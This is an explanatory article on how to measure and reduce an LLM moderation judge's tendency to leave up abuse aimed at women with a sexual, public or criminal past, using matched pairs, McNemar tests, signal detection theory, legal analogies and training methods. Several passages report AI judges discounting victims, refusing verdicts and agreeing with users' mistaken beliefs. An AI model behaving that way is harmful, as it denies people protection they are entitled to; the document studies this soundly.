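Suppose a researcher gives an LLM judge 1,000 *matched pairs*, each with two versions of a case that differ only in the woman's past. The numbers in this example are invented.

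| | Removed with the past | Left up with the past | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed without the past | 780 | 90 | 870 |
| Left up without the past | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

The judge removes 870 comments (87%) when given no information about the woman and 810 (81%) when given her past. The discount is 87 − 81 = 6 percentage points.

To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the researcher can use *McNemar's test*, which considers only the pairs with two different verdicts. There are 120 of these. If the past had no effect, each would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and we would expect about 60 in each direction. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

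*(90 − 30)² ÷ (90 + 30) = 3,600 ÷ 120 = 30*

A value above 3.84 occurs by chance about one time in twenty, and a value of 30 or more occurs by chance less than once in ten million times. The person's past conduct, or something that came with it, almost certainly changed the verdicts.

The statistic doesn't measure the size of the discount. If the same 90 and 30 changed verdicts had come from 10,000 pairs, the statistic would still be 30, but the gap would be only 0.6 points. A confidence interval for the gap is more useful. In the original example, the 95% interval runs from about 3.9 to 8.1 points.

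The share of changed verdicts (12% here) is a poor measure of the discount, because models sometimes change their verdicts when they judge the same case again. Random changes tend to go equally in both directions, so they cancel out in the gap between 87% and 81%. If 60 verdicts had changed in each direction, the share of changed verdicts would still be 12%, but the discount would be zero.

The neutral biography is still necessary because extra text can push verdicts in one direction. If the judge removes 86% of comments when the woman is a geography teacher, one of the six points probably comes from adding any biography, and the other five come from her past. The researcher should also run McNemar's test between the geography teacher version and the version that describes her past.

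When few verdicts change, the version of the test can change whether the result is statistically significant. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) give a medical example with 21 children, where the usual formula yields a p-value of 0.034 and the traditional "exact" version yields 0.070. Only the first is below the customary limit of 0.05. They recommend a compromise, the *mid-p* version, which yields 0.039. The mid-p version's false alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined, and it detected real differences almost as often as the usual formula.

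Smaller discounts take more pairs to detect. By the standard formula, about 260 pairs would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the six-point gap in this example. A two-point gap would take about 2,000 pairs if the verdicts differed in one pair in ten. Even a two-point gap would leave 20,000 more insults online on a platform that receives a million such reports.

### Many cases and several models

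McNemar's test compares two versions at a time. To analyse all 18 versions together, a researcher can use a *mixed-effects logistic model*, which estimates how each detail changes the odds of removal while allowing for the fact that some comments are easier to recognise as abuse than others. In a simplified form:

*log-odds of removal = baseline + effect of the past + effect of loaded wording + effect of the two together + adjustment for the case*

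The model adds effects together on the logarithm of the odds of removal, which are the chance that the comment comes down divided by the chance that it stays up. Each case has its own adjustment, which is high for a blatant insult and low for a subtle one. The study of everyday conflicts used the same structure, with the genders of the two people in place of the target's past conduct and the wording.

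Expressing a discount in odds can make it look larger than it is. In the worked example, past conduct cuts the odds of removal for a given case to about a third (30 ÷ 90), but the removal rate falls by only six percentage points. Researchers should therefore also report the change in percentage points.

The effect of past conduct may also differ between cases. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to consider adding a *random slope*, which lets the effect vary. Without one, the average discount can appear more certain than it is, because a few comments with very large gaps may account for most of the discount.

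*New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes a system's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. A moderation test can aim to measure either. The 1,000 pairs may show very precisely how a judge treats those 1,000 comments, but it is less certain how the judge would treat other insults, especially if the researcher wrote 50 variations on each of 20 ideas.

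Results may also depend on the model. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges assess the safety of 141 chatbot answers. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, while variation between repeats of the same question accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings of the prompt reduced the expected error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single run. Adding more wordings and repeating each run eight times reduced it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the cost of a single run.

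Part of that finding doesn't carry over to the discount, because a judge that is strict with everyone is equally strict with both halves of a pair. The relevant difference between judges is how much they discount. A researcher studying one platform should test the model and prompt that platform uses, while a claim about LLM judges in general requires testing several models.

### Less willing to act or less able to recognise abuse

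A target's past conduct can reduce removals in two ways. The judge may require a comment to seem worse before removing it, or may find abuse harder to tell apart from harmless remarks. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study decisions such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates these possibilities. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), written inside a large technology company, applies it to people who label posts for bullying.

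In this theory, each comment gives the judge some amount of evidence of abuse. Abusive comments give more on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The judge removes a comment when the evidence exceeds a *threshold*, written t. The distance between the averages of the two groups, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the judge can tell them apart. Both follow from the judge's errors:

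*t = Φ⁻¹(1 − share of harmless comments removed)*

*d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(share of abusive comments left up)*

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. For example, 90% becomes 1.28 standard deviations above the average.

The formulas require the researcher to include harmless comments, such as "Lovely beach!" and "I didn't like your last video", with and without information about the woman's past. Suppose the judge wrongly removes 10% of these when it knows nothing about her. The table shows two ways it could reach the 81% removal rate in the worked example.

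| | Abusive comments removed | Harmless comments removed | Threshold (t) | Ability to tell them apart (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known past | 87% | 10% | 1.28 | 2.41 |
| Past makes the judge less willing to act | 81% | 6.3% | 1.53 | 2.41 |
| Past makes abuse harder to recognise | 81% | 10% | 1.28 | 2.16 |

The women can lose the same amount of protection for two different reasons. The moderator may have a higher threshold for removing comments, in which case it also removes fewer harmless ones. Or it may be worse at telling abuse from harmless comments, in which case it misses more abuse without removing fewer harmless comments.

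*Fairness On The Ground* also shows how to infer from the judge's threshold how much weight it gives a missed insult relative to the wrongful removal of a harmless comment, assuming the threshold is the best one for those weights. If the test contains equal numbers of abusive and harmless comments, a missed insult counts 0.83 times as much as a wrongful removal when the judge has no information about the woman. When it is given a past that raises its threshold, a missed insult counts 0.46 times as much as a wrongful removal, a little over half the earlier weight.

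That figure describes the judge's behaviour but doesn't explain it. The judge may require more proof before it acts for her, or it may rate every comment about her as less harmful, and the two have the same effect on its errors. The method also assumes that comments fall into two overlapping groups with equal spread. *Fairness On The Ground* warns that the method fails if there is a third group of ambiguous posts.

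The assumption of equal spread may also be wrong for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three small models answer factual questions and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed both the threshold and the measured ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A moderation test should therefore keep the temperature fixed. If the system produces scores, the researcher can also compare its errors at many thresholds instead of one.

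### Refusals, ratings and repeat runs

A judge may refuse to give a verdict, and excluding those cases can reverse the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the judge receives 1,000 abusive comments in each version.

| | Removed | Left up | Refused | Removal rate without refusals | Removal rate with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known past | 800 | 100 | 100 | 88.9% | 80% |
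| Past added | 720 | 80 | 200 | 90% | 72% |

When refusals are excluded, people whose past conduct seems to invite harm appear to get slightly more protection. But if the platform leaves a comment up whenever the judge refuses, the discount is eight points. The researcher should therefore record refusals as a separate outcome and calculate the discount for each way the platform might handle them.

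A judge that agrees to act may still protect some people less than others. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) examines how models that agree to help give different advice depending on the user's identity. A moderation test could similarly record whether the judge only removes the comment or also warns the stranger, and whether its explanation criticises the woman.

The researcher should measure severity, blame and action separately, because people in Pacilli and colleagues' experiment blamed Paola and withheld help from her for different reasons. The researcher should also ask each question in its own conversation. Otherwise, rating how much a woman is to blame may affect the model's later verdict, even though no platform had asked it to consider blame. Each case should get a new conversation too, because *AMEL* (2026), a study of 12 models, found that earlier messages in a conversation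 shifted later judgments.

Rating scales need room at both ends, so that scores don't pile up at the maximum, as Alicia's did in Liu's experiment. A small pilot would reveal this problem in time to use less extreme cases. If the probability of each answer is available, the researcher should record that too. Yang and colleagues found that changing a biography from male to female measurably lowered the probability that a Qwen model would identify the person as a professor rather than a nurse, but it changed less than 1% more answers than a paraphrase did.

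Repeating each case shows how much a judge's verdicts vary when the case stays the same. *EQUITRIAGE* notes that models don't always repeat their answers even at temperature zero, which should make the output as predictable as possible. The amount of variation may also depend on the subject. In Messing's safety test, repeated verdicts varied far more for answers about sex crimes than for those about specialised advice. A few repeats of every case are worthwhile in a test about sexual pasts, but they don't replace the neutral biography. In the medical study that Yang and colleagues re-examined, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 disappeared after comparison with a paraphrase.

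### What invented cases leave out

A vignette makes a person's past easy to notice. It may describe a woman in two sentences, one of which says that she sells adult videos, while the same fact could be hard to find among hundreds of other posts on a real profile. The discount could therefore be larger in the test than on the platform. It could also be smaller, because a short case with an obviously irrelevant detail may look like a test of fairness, and a model may answer it more carefully than an ordinary report.

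Hartmann and colleagues found that the effect of swapping one group for another varied more in realistic sentences than in templates, and they attribute this to the additional context. A better test would start with real abusive comments, remove anything that identifies the people involved, and then add the target's past conduct. The study of everyday conflicts edited Reddit posts in a similar way, using GPT-4o to change people's genders. Human raters scored a sample of the rewritten posts at 4.2 out of 5 for naturalness and found 97.2% of them internally consistent. In a separate check, the majority of raters identified the intended gender of each person in only 88% of the posts, so even careful editing introduces some errors.

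The test also depends on giving the judge the same information the platform would. It can't detect protection that a woman lost before her case reached the judge.

### What platform records would add

Platform records could show which reports the judge received, what information it had about each woman and what happened after an appeal. Qualified researchers have been able to request such data from very large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act since 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. For restricted data, a regulator must vet the researchers and make the request for them.

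Researchers would almost certainly need the restricted route to get moderation prompts and rejected reports. They must specify the data they want and show that it is necessary and proportionate, which is difficult when they don't know what a platform stores. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls this problem the "data standoff". The public database of moderation decisions is no substitute, because it records moderation actions (European Commission, 2025) and can't show how much abuse the platforms left up.

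Platforms also rarely know who belongs to which group. *Fairness On The Ground* notes that they seldom collect sensitive details such as religion or sexual orientation, and that guessing them adds many errors. A list of users who sell sex would endanger them if it leaked. Women who volunteer their own reports for a study would be a safer source, though they may not be typical.

Even perfect records would not contain matched pairs of comments that differ only in whom they target. If a platform removes 81% of reported comments about sex workers and 87% of those about other women, the gap may reflect differences in the comments themselves. Researchers can adjust for the differences they know about, but *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) explains that such comparisons can mislead when they omit something that influenced the decision.

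Another method is to check how often the platform's removals were correct. If experts confirm 95% of the posts removed for abusing sex workers but only 85% of those removed for abusing other women, the platform may have required more proof before it helped the sex workers. This too can mislead, because the abuse of sex workers may have been more blatant. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives a hypothetical example in which the rates at which police search drivers and the success rates of those searches both suggest discrimination against one group, although the police require less evidence to search the other.

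Researchers can measure the discount by looking only at borderline decisions. Suppose a platform removes comments that score above 0.80, and experts review those that score close to 0.80 without knowing anything about the targets. If they find that 50% of the comments aimed at unknown women are abusive, compared with 70% of those aimed at women who sell adult content, the platform is requiring stronger evidence before it protects the second group. *Fairness On The Ground* recommends this comparison for automated systems. It works only if the experts apply the rule correctly and the system produces scores, which an LLM judge may not do.

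A platform could avoid most of these problems by running the matched-pair test on its own system. It would take a sample of past reports, add or remove information about each target's past, and send both versions through its current judge without acting on the new verdicts. The test would use real comments and the prompt in daily use, and the two versions in each pair would still differ only in that information.

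## How to reduce the discount

A platform that finds a discount can hide the target's past from the model, tell the model to ignore it, control when the model considers it, retrain the model, or catch the mistakes afterwards. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on moderation. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with AI models on other tasks and from courts, which have spent fifty years trying to stop juries from holding a woman's sexual history against her.

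### Withholding the past

An LLM judge can't hold a fact against the woman in the holiday photo if it never learns the fact. *Rape shield* laws apply this idea to trials. Before the 1970s, American courts routinely let jurors hear about a complainant's sexual history. Albin (2026), in *The Persistence of Rape Mythology*, traces the practice to two beliefs, known as the twin myths: that a sexually active woman is more likely to have consented on the occasion in question, and that she is less believable. Michigan passed the first rape shield law in 1974, and Congress added Rule 412 to the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1978. The current rule bars evidence of an alleged victim's other sexual behaviour or "sexual predisposition" in cases about sexual misconduct. A judge in a criminal trial may still admit:

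- specific incidents which suggest that someone other than the defendant was the source of semen, an injury or other physical evidence
- specific incidents between the victim and the defendant, if the defence offers them to prove consent or the prosecution offers them
- evidence that the defendant has a constitutional right to present.

Anyone who wants to use an exception must file a motion that describes the evidence and states its purpose. In civil cases the judge has more freedom and weighs the evidence's value against the unfair prejudice it could cause.

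A platform could write a similar rule into the software that assembles the judge's prompt. By default, the software would leave out the woman's profile, her old posts and any news about her. It would add a fact only if the moderation rule makes that fact relevant. For example, it would not mention her work when the judge applies the rule on insults. The rule on intimate images depends on consent, so the software would include whether she had released that particular image.

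Evidence from mock trials suggests that withholding information about a person's past conduct helps a little. In *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence*, Fraser, Pica and Pozzulo (2025) had 484 Canadian students read a transcript of a sexual assault trial. Some learned that the complainant and the defendant had previously had consensual sex, while the others were told nothing about an earlier relationship. Participants rated the defendant's guilt at 59 out of 100 if they knew about the history and 66 if they didn't. Of those who knew, 55% voted to convict, compared with 64% of those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. But among participants who were least inclined to reject rape myths, the odds of a guilty verdict were 2.1 times as high without the history. Withholding may help most when the judge is most biased. However, the students read about sex with the defendant,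 which is often admissible under Rule 412.

Researchers know less about how the laws work in real courts. Albin notes that no comprehensive study has measured how often American judges admit sexual history. Quilter and McNamara read the transcripts of 75 trials in New South Wales, Australia, for *Experience of Complainants of Adult Sexual Offences in the District Court* (2023). Lawyers raised the complainant's sexual experience in at least 38 of them. Judges generally followed the required procedure but often allowed all or most of the lawyers' proposed questions because the evidence fitted an exception. Defence lawyers could also ask about flirting and other parts of the complainant's past that supposedly affected her credibility. The 75 trials weren't a representative sample, but they show that judges can apply a shield law as written and still admit a great deal of evidence about the complainant's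 past.

Hiding a person's past conduct from an AI moderator would work only partly. Software might delete "sells adult videos" from a profile but leave a username or a link that gives the same information. It can't remove the reference to a woman's work from the comment "go back to your subscribers, whore" without changing the comment being judged. If the woman is a celebrity, the model can link her name to her career even when the profile is hidden.

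Withholding context can also hide facts the judge needs. If a studio posts a scene with the performer's signed release, a judge that doesn't see the release may remove a video she wants online. If she calls herself a whore as a joke and a fellow performer greets her with the same word, a judge that sees only the greeting will probably take it for abuse. If she calls a commenter a parasite and he replies "You disgust me", his reply is part of a quarrel, which some platforms' rules treat differently from an unprovoked attack.

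Sometimes a comment is harmful because of the woman's past. If she sells adult videos under a stage name, "Does your daughter's school know?" under her holiday photo is probably a threat to expose her. An AI moderator without information about her work will leave it up because it looks like an innocent question. A platform could reduce this problem by letting her include any facts she likes in her report. Rule 412 has a similar asymmetry, because the defence can offer an alleged victim's sexual history with the defendant only to prove consent, while the prosecution doesn't face that limit.

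Lawyers disagree about how narrow the exceptions to rape shield laws should be. Cavallaro (2019) objects in *Rape Shield Evidence and the Hierarchy of Impeachment* that a rule forbidding everything it doesn't list creates "nearly impossible problems of foresight". A platform's policy team would have the same difficulty, with far more varied cases and far less time for each.

### Telling the judge to ignore it

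When the AI moderator has to see the thread or the profile, the easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Ignore what the woman does for a living." Trial judges give jurors similar instructions about evidence they should not have heard. In 2006 Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that such evidence still affected verdicts after an instruction to disregard it. Jurors complied better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

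The reason given for ignoring information also matters. In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors largely set aside a wiretap recording when told it was barely audible, but not when told the police had obtained it illegally. They seemed to care more about whether the evidence was reliable than about whether the law allowed it. Legal training doesn't solve the problem. In 2005 Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski reported that an alleged rape victim's sexual history influenced professional judges even though it was inadmissible.

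Language models sometimes follow these instructions better than people do. In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude 2 to make hypothetical decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Telling the model to ignore demographic details, or that discrimination was illegal, greatly reduced the differences between groups. But in 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that similar instructions failed in hiring decisions once the prompt included details such as a real company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. A moderation report that includes a thread and a profile contains at least as much detail, so a platform should test an instruction on prompts as long and messy as its real ones.

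Models distinguish relevant from irrelevant information to some extent without being told to. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which models chose which of two groups to save. One version of the prompt included a survey in which people preferred saving one group. Another included a survey in which that group listened to more jazz. For nearly all the models, the relevant survey had more than twice the effect of the irrelevant one, but the jazz survey could still shift their choices significantly. An LLM judge might find it harder to disregard a woman's sex work than her taste in music, because much of the text it learned from treats sex work as relevant to what she deserves.

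Research on jurors suggests giving the model a reason for the instruction. "Her work doesn't change whether this comment degrades her" may work better than "Ignore her work", and it still lets the model use her work as evidence of a threat. Nobody appears to have compared the two wordings for content moderation, although a matched-pair test could compare them in an afternoon.

### Deciding in a fixed order

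A judge that has already decided whether a comment breaks the rule has less opportunity to let the woman's past affect that decision. Law reformers in England have proposed a comparable structure for sexual history evidence. English law currently admits such evidence only if it fits one of several categories. The Law Commission's *Evidence in Sexual Offences Prosecutions* (2025) recommends that judges instead ask whether the evidence has substantial value in proving something that matters substantially to the case, and whether the court could admit it without significantly prejudicing the proper administration of justice. Judges would have to consider listed factors, including the risk of introducing myths. *Sexual Behaviour Evidence in the Court of Appeal (Criminal Division)* (Brewis and Dargue, 2025), which analyses 152 appeal judgments, independently makes a broadly similar recommendation.

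*Reforming the admissibility of evidence of other sexual behaviour*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, argues that the existing tests are probably the strictest in criminal evidence law and still often miss what is relevant. This gives reason to doubt that stricter wording will help, but it also supports asking directly what a piece of evidence would prove.

Canada's statute goes further and names the twin myths as forbidden inferences. A judge who admits sexual history must also explain how it is relevant. Albin describes *R v Goldfinch*, in which a man accused of sexual assault wanted jurors to know that he and the complainant were "friends with benefits". He said this was only context. The trial judge admitted the evidence but told the jury not to infer consent from it, and the jury acquitted him. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 2019 that the judge should have excluded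 the evidence, because it could only add the forbidden inference that she had probably agreed this time too.

Requiring judges to give reasons doesn't prevent them from reasoning badly. In another Canadian case, a judge admitted evidence of a complainant's earlier encounters with the defendants on the ground that people are more likely to have sex with an existing partner. But because he had to explain his decision, readers can see the mistake. An LLM judge that mentions a woman's work as "context" should likewise have to state what her work proves.

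Suppose the platform's original prompt gives the judge the stranger's comment, the woman's profile and a news story, and asks, "Should this comment stay up?" That question invites the judge to consider what she deserves. The platform could divide the task into three steps:

1. The judge receives only the rule and the comment. "The rule forbids comments that degrade a person. Someone posted this under a stranger's holiday photo. Does it break the rule, and how severe is it from 1 to 5? Do not guess who the woman is."
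2. If the comment breaks the rule, the judge receives the thread and any facts that the exceptions call for. "Leave the comment up only if the woman agreed to it, if it quotes abuse in order to criticise it, or if a friend is using the word affectionately. Quote the passage that proves the exception."
3. If the judge relies on anything the woman did before, it has to justify this. "Name the exception that this fact helps to prove, and explain how. Her work, fame or criminal record is not an exception."

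"Worthless whore" now gets the same severity rating for all four women, apart from random variation. In the second step, the judge might still suggest that subscribers pay the seller of adult content to stage such exchanges. But it would have to quote a passage showing that she had arranged this exchange with this stranger, and no such passage exists. A real platform would use its own exceptions, including any for criticism of public figures. It would also need another way to handle comments like the one about the daughter's school, which look harmless in the first step. If the woman reported the comment and explained the threat, the platform could send it straight to a judge with the facts she supplied.

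The extra steps need little computing power if most comments pass the first one. If one reported comment in five breaks the rule, the second step adds 20% to the number of model runs. Writing exceptions that cover real cases is the larger burden.

Some moderation models accept a written policy as part of their input, which makes such changes easier. Google's ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a post breaks the policy it receives. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reasons through a policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI acknowledged that this can be slow, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may still be more accurate. In Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs, only the systems with a policy in the prompt responded to new definitions. Rewording could not correct Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard.

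ShieldGemma's leniency in that audit is a reason to test each exception on real abuse. When the policy allowed reclaimed slurs, the model's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. If posts were removed at a threshold of 0.50, a drop of 0.06 would leave up an insult that had scored 0.54. Deciding whether a post breaks the policy before considering the exception might prevent this, because the exception couldn't lower the original score. No study described here has tested that order on moderation.

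A model could also rewrite loaded descriptions in neutral language before the judge reads them. Huang and colleagues tried this with clinical notes and had limited success, but they had each model rewrite the notes for itself. A platform could instead use a different model that is less susceptible to the loaded wording.

### Training the model

Developers can also train a model to give the same verdict with and without the woman's past. The simplest method uses matched pairs as training data. Developers take a comment that people have labelled as abuse, add different pasts to copies of it, and give every copy the same label. They can also penalise the model directly for treating the copies differently:

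*Training error = error on the labels + λ × |score without the past − score with the past|*

The number λ sets how much a difference between the two scores matters compared with a wrong label. At zero, the model learns only from the labels. If λ is very large, the model may learn to ignore past conduct even where it is relevant, so the training data also needs cases where that conduct should change the verdict, such as a video with a signed release.

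In 2019, Sahaj Garg and colleagues at Google tested this kind of penalty on a moderation classifier that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but "Some people are straight" as harmless. Both the penalty and replacing identity words with a neutral marker reduced such differences without making the classifier less accurate overall. The researchers swapped single words, but a person's sexual or criminal past may be spread across a profile, a thread and a news story, so developers would need realistic altered versions of all three.

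In *consistency training*, the model judges a comment without seeing the target's past, and developers then train it to give the same answer when that past is included. This needs no human labels. In 2024 James Chua and colleagues used the method to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist users' hints about the right answer. On new tasks, the training reduced biased reasoning by 86% for the kind of hint it used, but by only 37% on average for other kinds of bias. In 2025 Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that consistency training also made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs or comply with disguised harmful requests. Neither experiment involved victims or moderation. The smaller improvement on other biases suggests that a platform should train directly on examples with sexual, public and criminal pasts rather than rely on general training.

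Consistency training can only make the judge as good as it already is when it isn't given the person's past. In the worked example of 1,000 matched pairs, perfect consistency training would raise the number of comments the judge removes when given the women's pasts from 810 to 870. It would remove the 90 comments it had left up because of the past, but it would leave up 30 that it had removed only when given the past. It would still miss the 100 insults that it missed in both versions.

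A third approach changes the model's calculations while it is running. A language model represents a case internally as long lists of numbers, and a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in them. Developers can find that direction by comparing cases that differ only in gender, then set every case to the same neutral position along it. In their hiring tests, Karvonen and Marks found that this usually reduced differences between groups to under 1%, and always to under 2.5%, in the same realistic prompts where written instructions had failed. The change had little effect on the models' other abilities.

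Past conduct may be harder to isolate than race or gender. "Sex work" might share a direction with sexual content in general, and a judge that couldn't represent sexual content would not understand many insults. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a platform doesn't have if it rents a model from another company.

Training a model to disregard who someone is can also lead it to disregard what they report. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested how leading models used information from people with different descriptions. When the prompt did not describe the person, the models treated the information as worthless in 13% of sessions. In the comparison with the widest gap, they declined to assess a Black person's report 46% of the time and a white person's 9%. When they did assess the reports, they trusted the Black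 person slightly more. The paper attributes this to training that discourages models from using race and similar attributes. An AI judge trained never to consider sex work might likewise set aside a woman's statement that a subscriber stole her video, because the statement mentions her work. Developers should check both that the judge ignores her past and that it still uses her evidence.

### Checking the verdicts

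A discount can return whenever a company changes the model, the prompt or the policy. A platform should repeat its matched-pair test after each change, using new comments so that developers can't tune the model to the old ones.

A platform can also check live cases for the discount. When the AI judge leaves up a comment in a case that includes a woman's past, software can resubmit the case without her past. If the second verdict is to remove the comment, a person reviews it. In the worked example, the judge left up 190 comments when the cases included the women's pasts. All 190 broke the rule, and this check would send 90 of them to a person, so it would catch nearly half of the mistakes. On a real platform, some disagreements would concern harmless comments and others would be random. Reviewers would have to sort these out, but they would still read far fewer cases than if they checked every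 comment the judge left up.

The reviewer may share the judge's bias, so the platform could first show the reviewer only the comment and the rule, and record a provisional decision. It would reveal the woman's past only if an exception depends on it, and the reviewer would have to give a reason for changing the decision.

Appeals can catch other mistakes, especially if the woman knows which fact counted against her. The Law Commission recommends that complainants have a right to be heard, with independent legal advice and representation, when someone applies to use their sexual history in court. According to *ESOP Impact Assessment* (2026), the extra court time for these hearings would cost £0.63 million a year. A platform could offer a much cheaper version by telling the woman, "We left this up because we believe you agreed to it", and letting her reply. A different model or a person should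 decide the appeal, because the same model with the same prompt will probably repeat its mistake.

A woman who expects a platform to side with her abuser may not appeal when it rejects her report, so reviewers should also check a random sample of rejected reports that nobody appealed. Letting trusted friends report on a victim's behalf, as the Oversight Board has proposed, would also help some of these women.

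### Overcorrection

A platform can close the gap by lowering the threshold for removing comments aimed at the women who had lost protection. This restores equal treatment if the judge had only required more evidence before removing those comments, and the threshold is lowered to the usual level. But if the women's pasts made abuse harder for the judge to recognise, a lower threshold also removes harmless comments.

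In the earlier signal detection example, the judge removed 81% of abusive comments and 10% of harmless ones when a woman's past made abuse harder to recognise. To remove 87% of the abusive comments without getting better at telling the two apart, it would have to remove about 15% of the harmless ones. If she received 1,000 abusive comments and 10,000 harmless ones, the judge would remove 60 more abusive comments and about 500 more harmless ones. The harmless comments removed could include jokes from friends, questions from customers and fair criticism of her work.

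A model trained on many examples of abused sex workers could also remove adult performers' own posts, because it might treat a performer's advertisement as evidence that someone is exploiting her. Some commercial moderation services already wrongly flag sexual words as signs of hate. The training data should therefore include plenty of consensual adult content that the platform allows, and posts in which performers discuss their work.

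Training a model to reduce the discount could make it remove legitimate criticism of public figures. Meta's rules allow "You are filth" under a celebrity's photo but not under a private woman's. If developers used those two cases as a matched pair and trained the model to treat them alike, it would learn to break the rule. It might also remove "You disgust me" when a voter says it to a minister. Matched pairs should therefore differ only in facts that the policy treats as irrelevant. A company that thinks its policy gives celebrities too little protection should change the policy openly, where users can object, rather than through training.

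### How large a gap to accept

No written rule calls for a discount, so the target should be zero. But no test can prove that a gap is exactly zero, so a platform needs to decide in advance what result would make it delay or withdraw a model. It could set a limit of two percentage points and require the whole 95% confidence interval to fall within it. Finding no significant difference would not be enough, because a company could get that result by running a very small test.

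Suppose the platform retrains the judge and tests it on 1,000 new pairs. The target's past conduct causes the judge to leave up 25 comments it would otherwise have removed, and to remove 20 it would otherwise have left up. The discount is 0.5 points, with an interval from about −0.8 to 1.8, so the judge passes. It would fail with a limit of one point, even though the measured discount is only half a point. If the discount and the share of changed verdicts stayed the same, the platform would need about 7,000 pairs to show that the discount was below one point.

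The limit should apply in both directions, since a large negative discount would mean the judge had begun to favour people with a particular past. The platform also needs a separate limit for the wrongful removal of harmless comments, or it could pass by deleting almost everything. It should apply both limits to each type of past separately, because a large discount against a small group may barely change the average.

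Limits should be stricter for more serious harm. A platform might tolerate a two-point gap for rude remarks but insist on a much smaller one for threats and stolen intimate images, where each mistake can do lasting damage. It would need larger tests to detect the smaller gap, and until it has them, it should have people review more of the verdicts in those cases.
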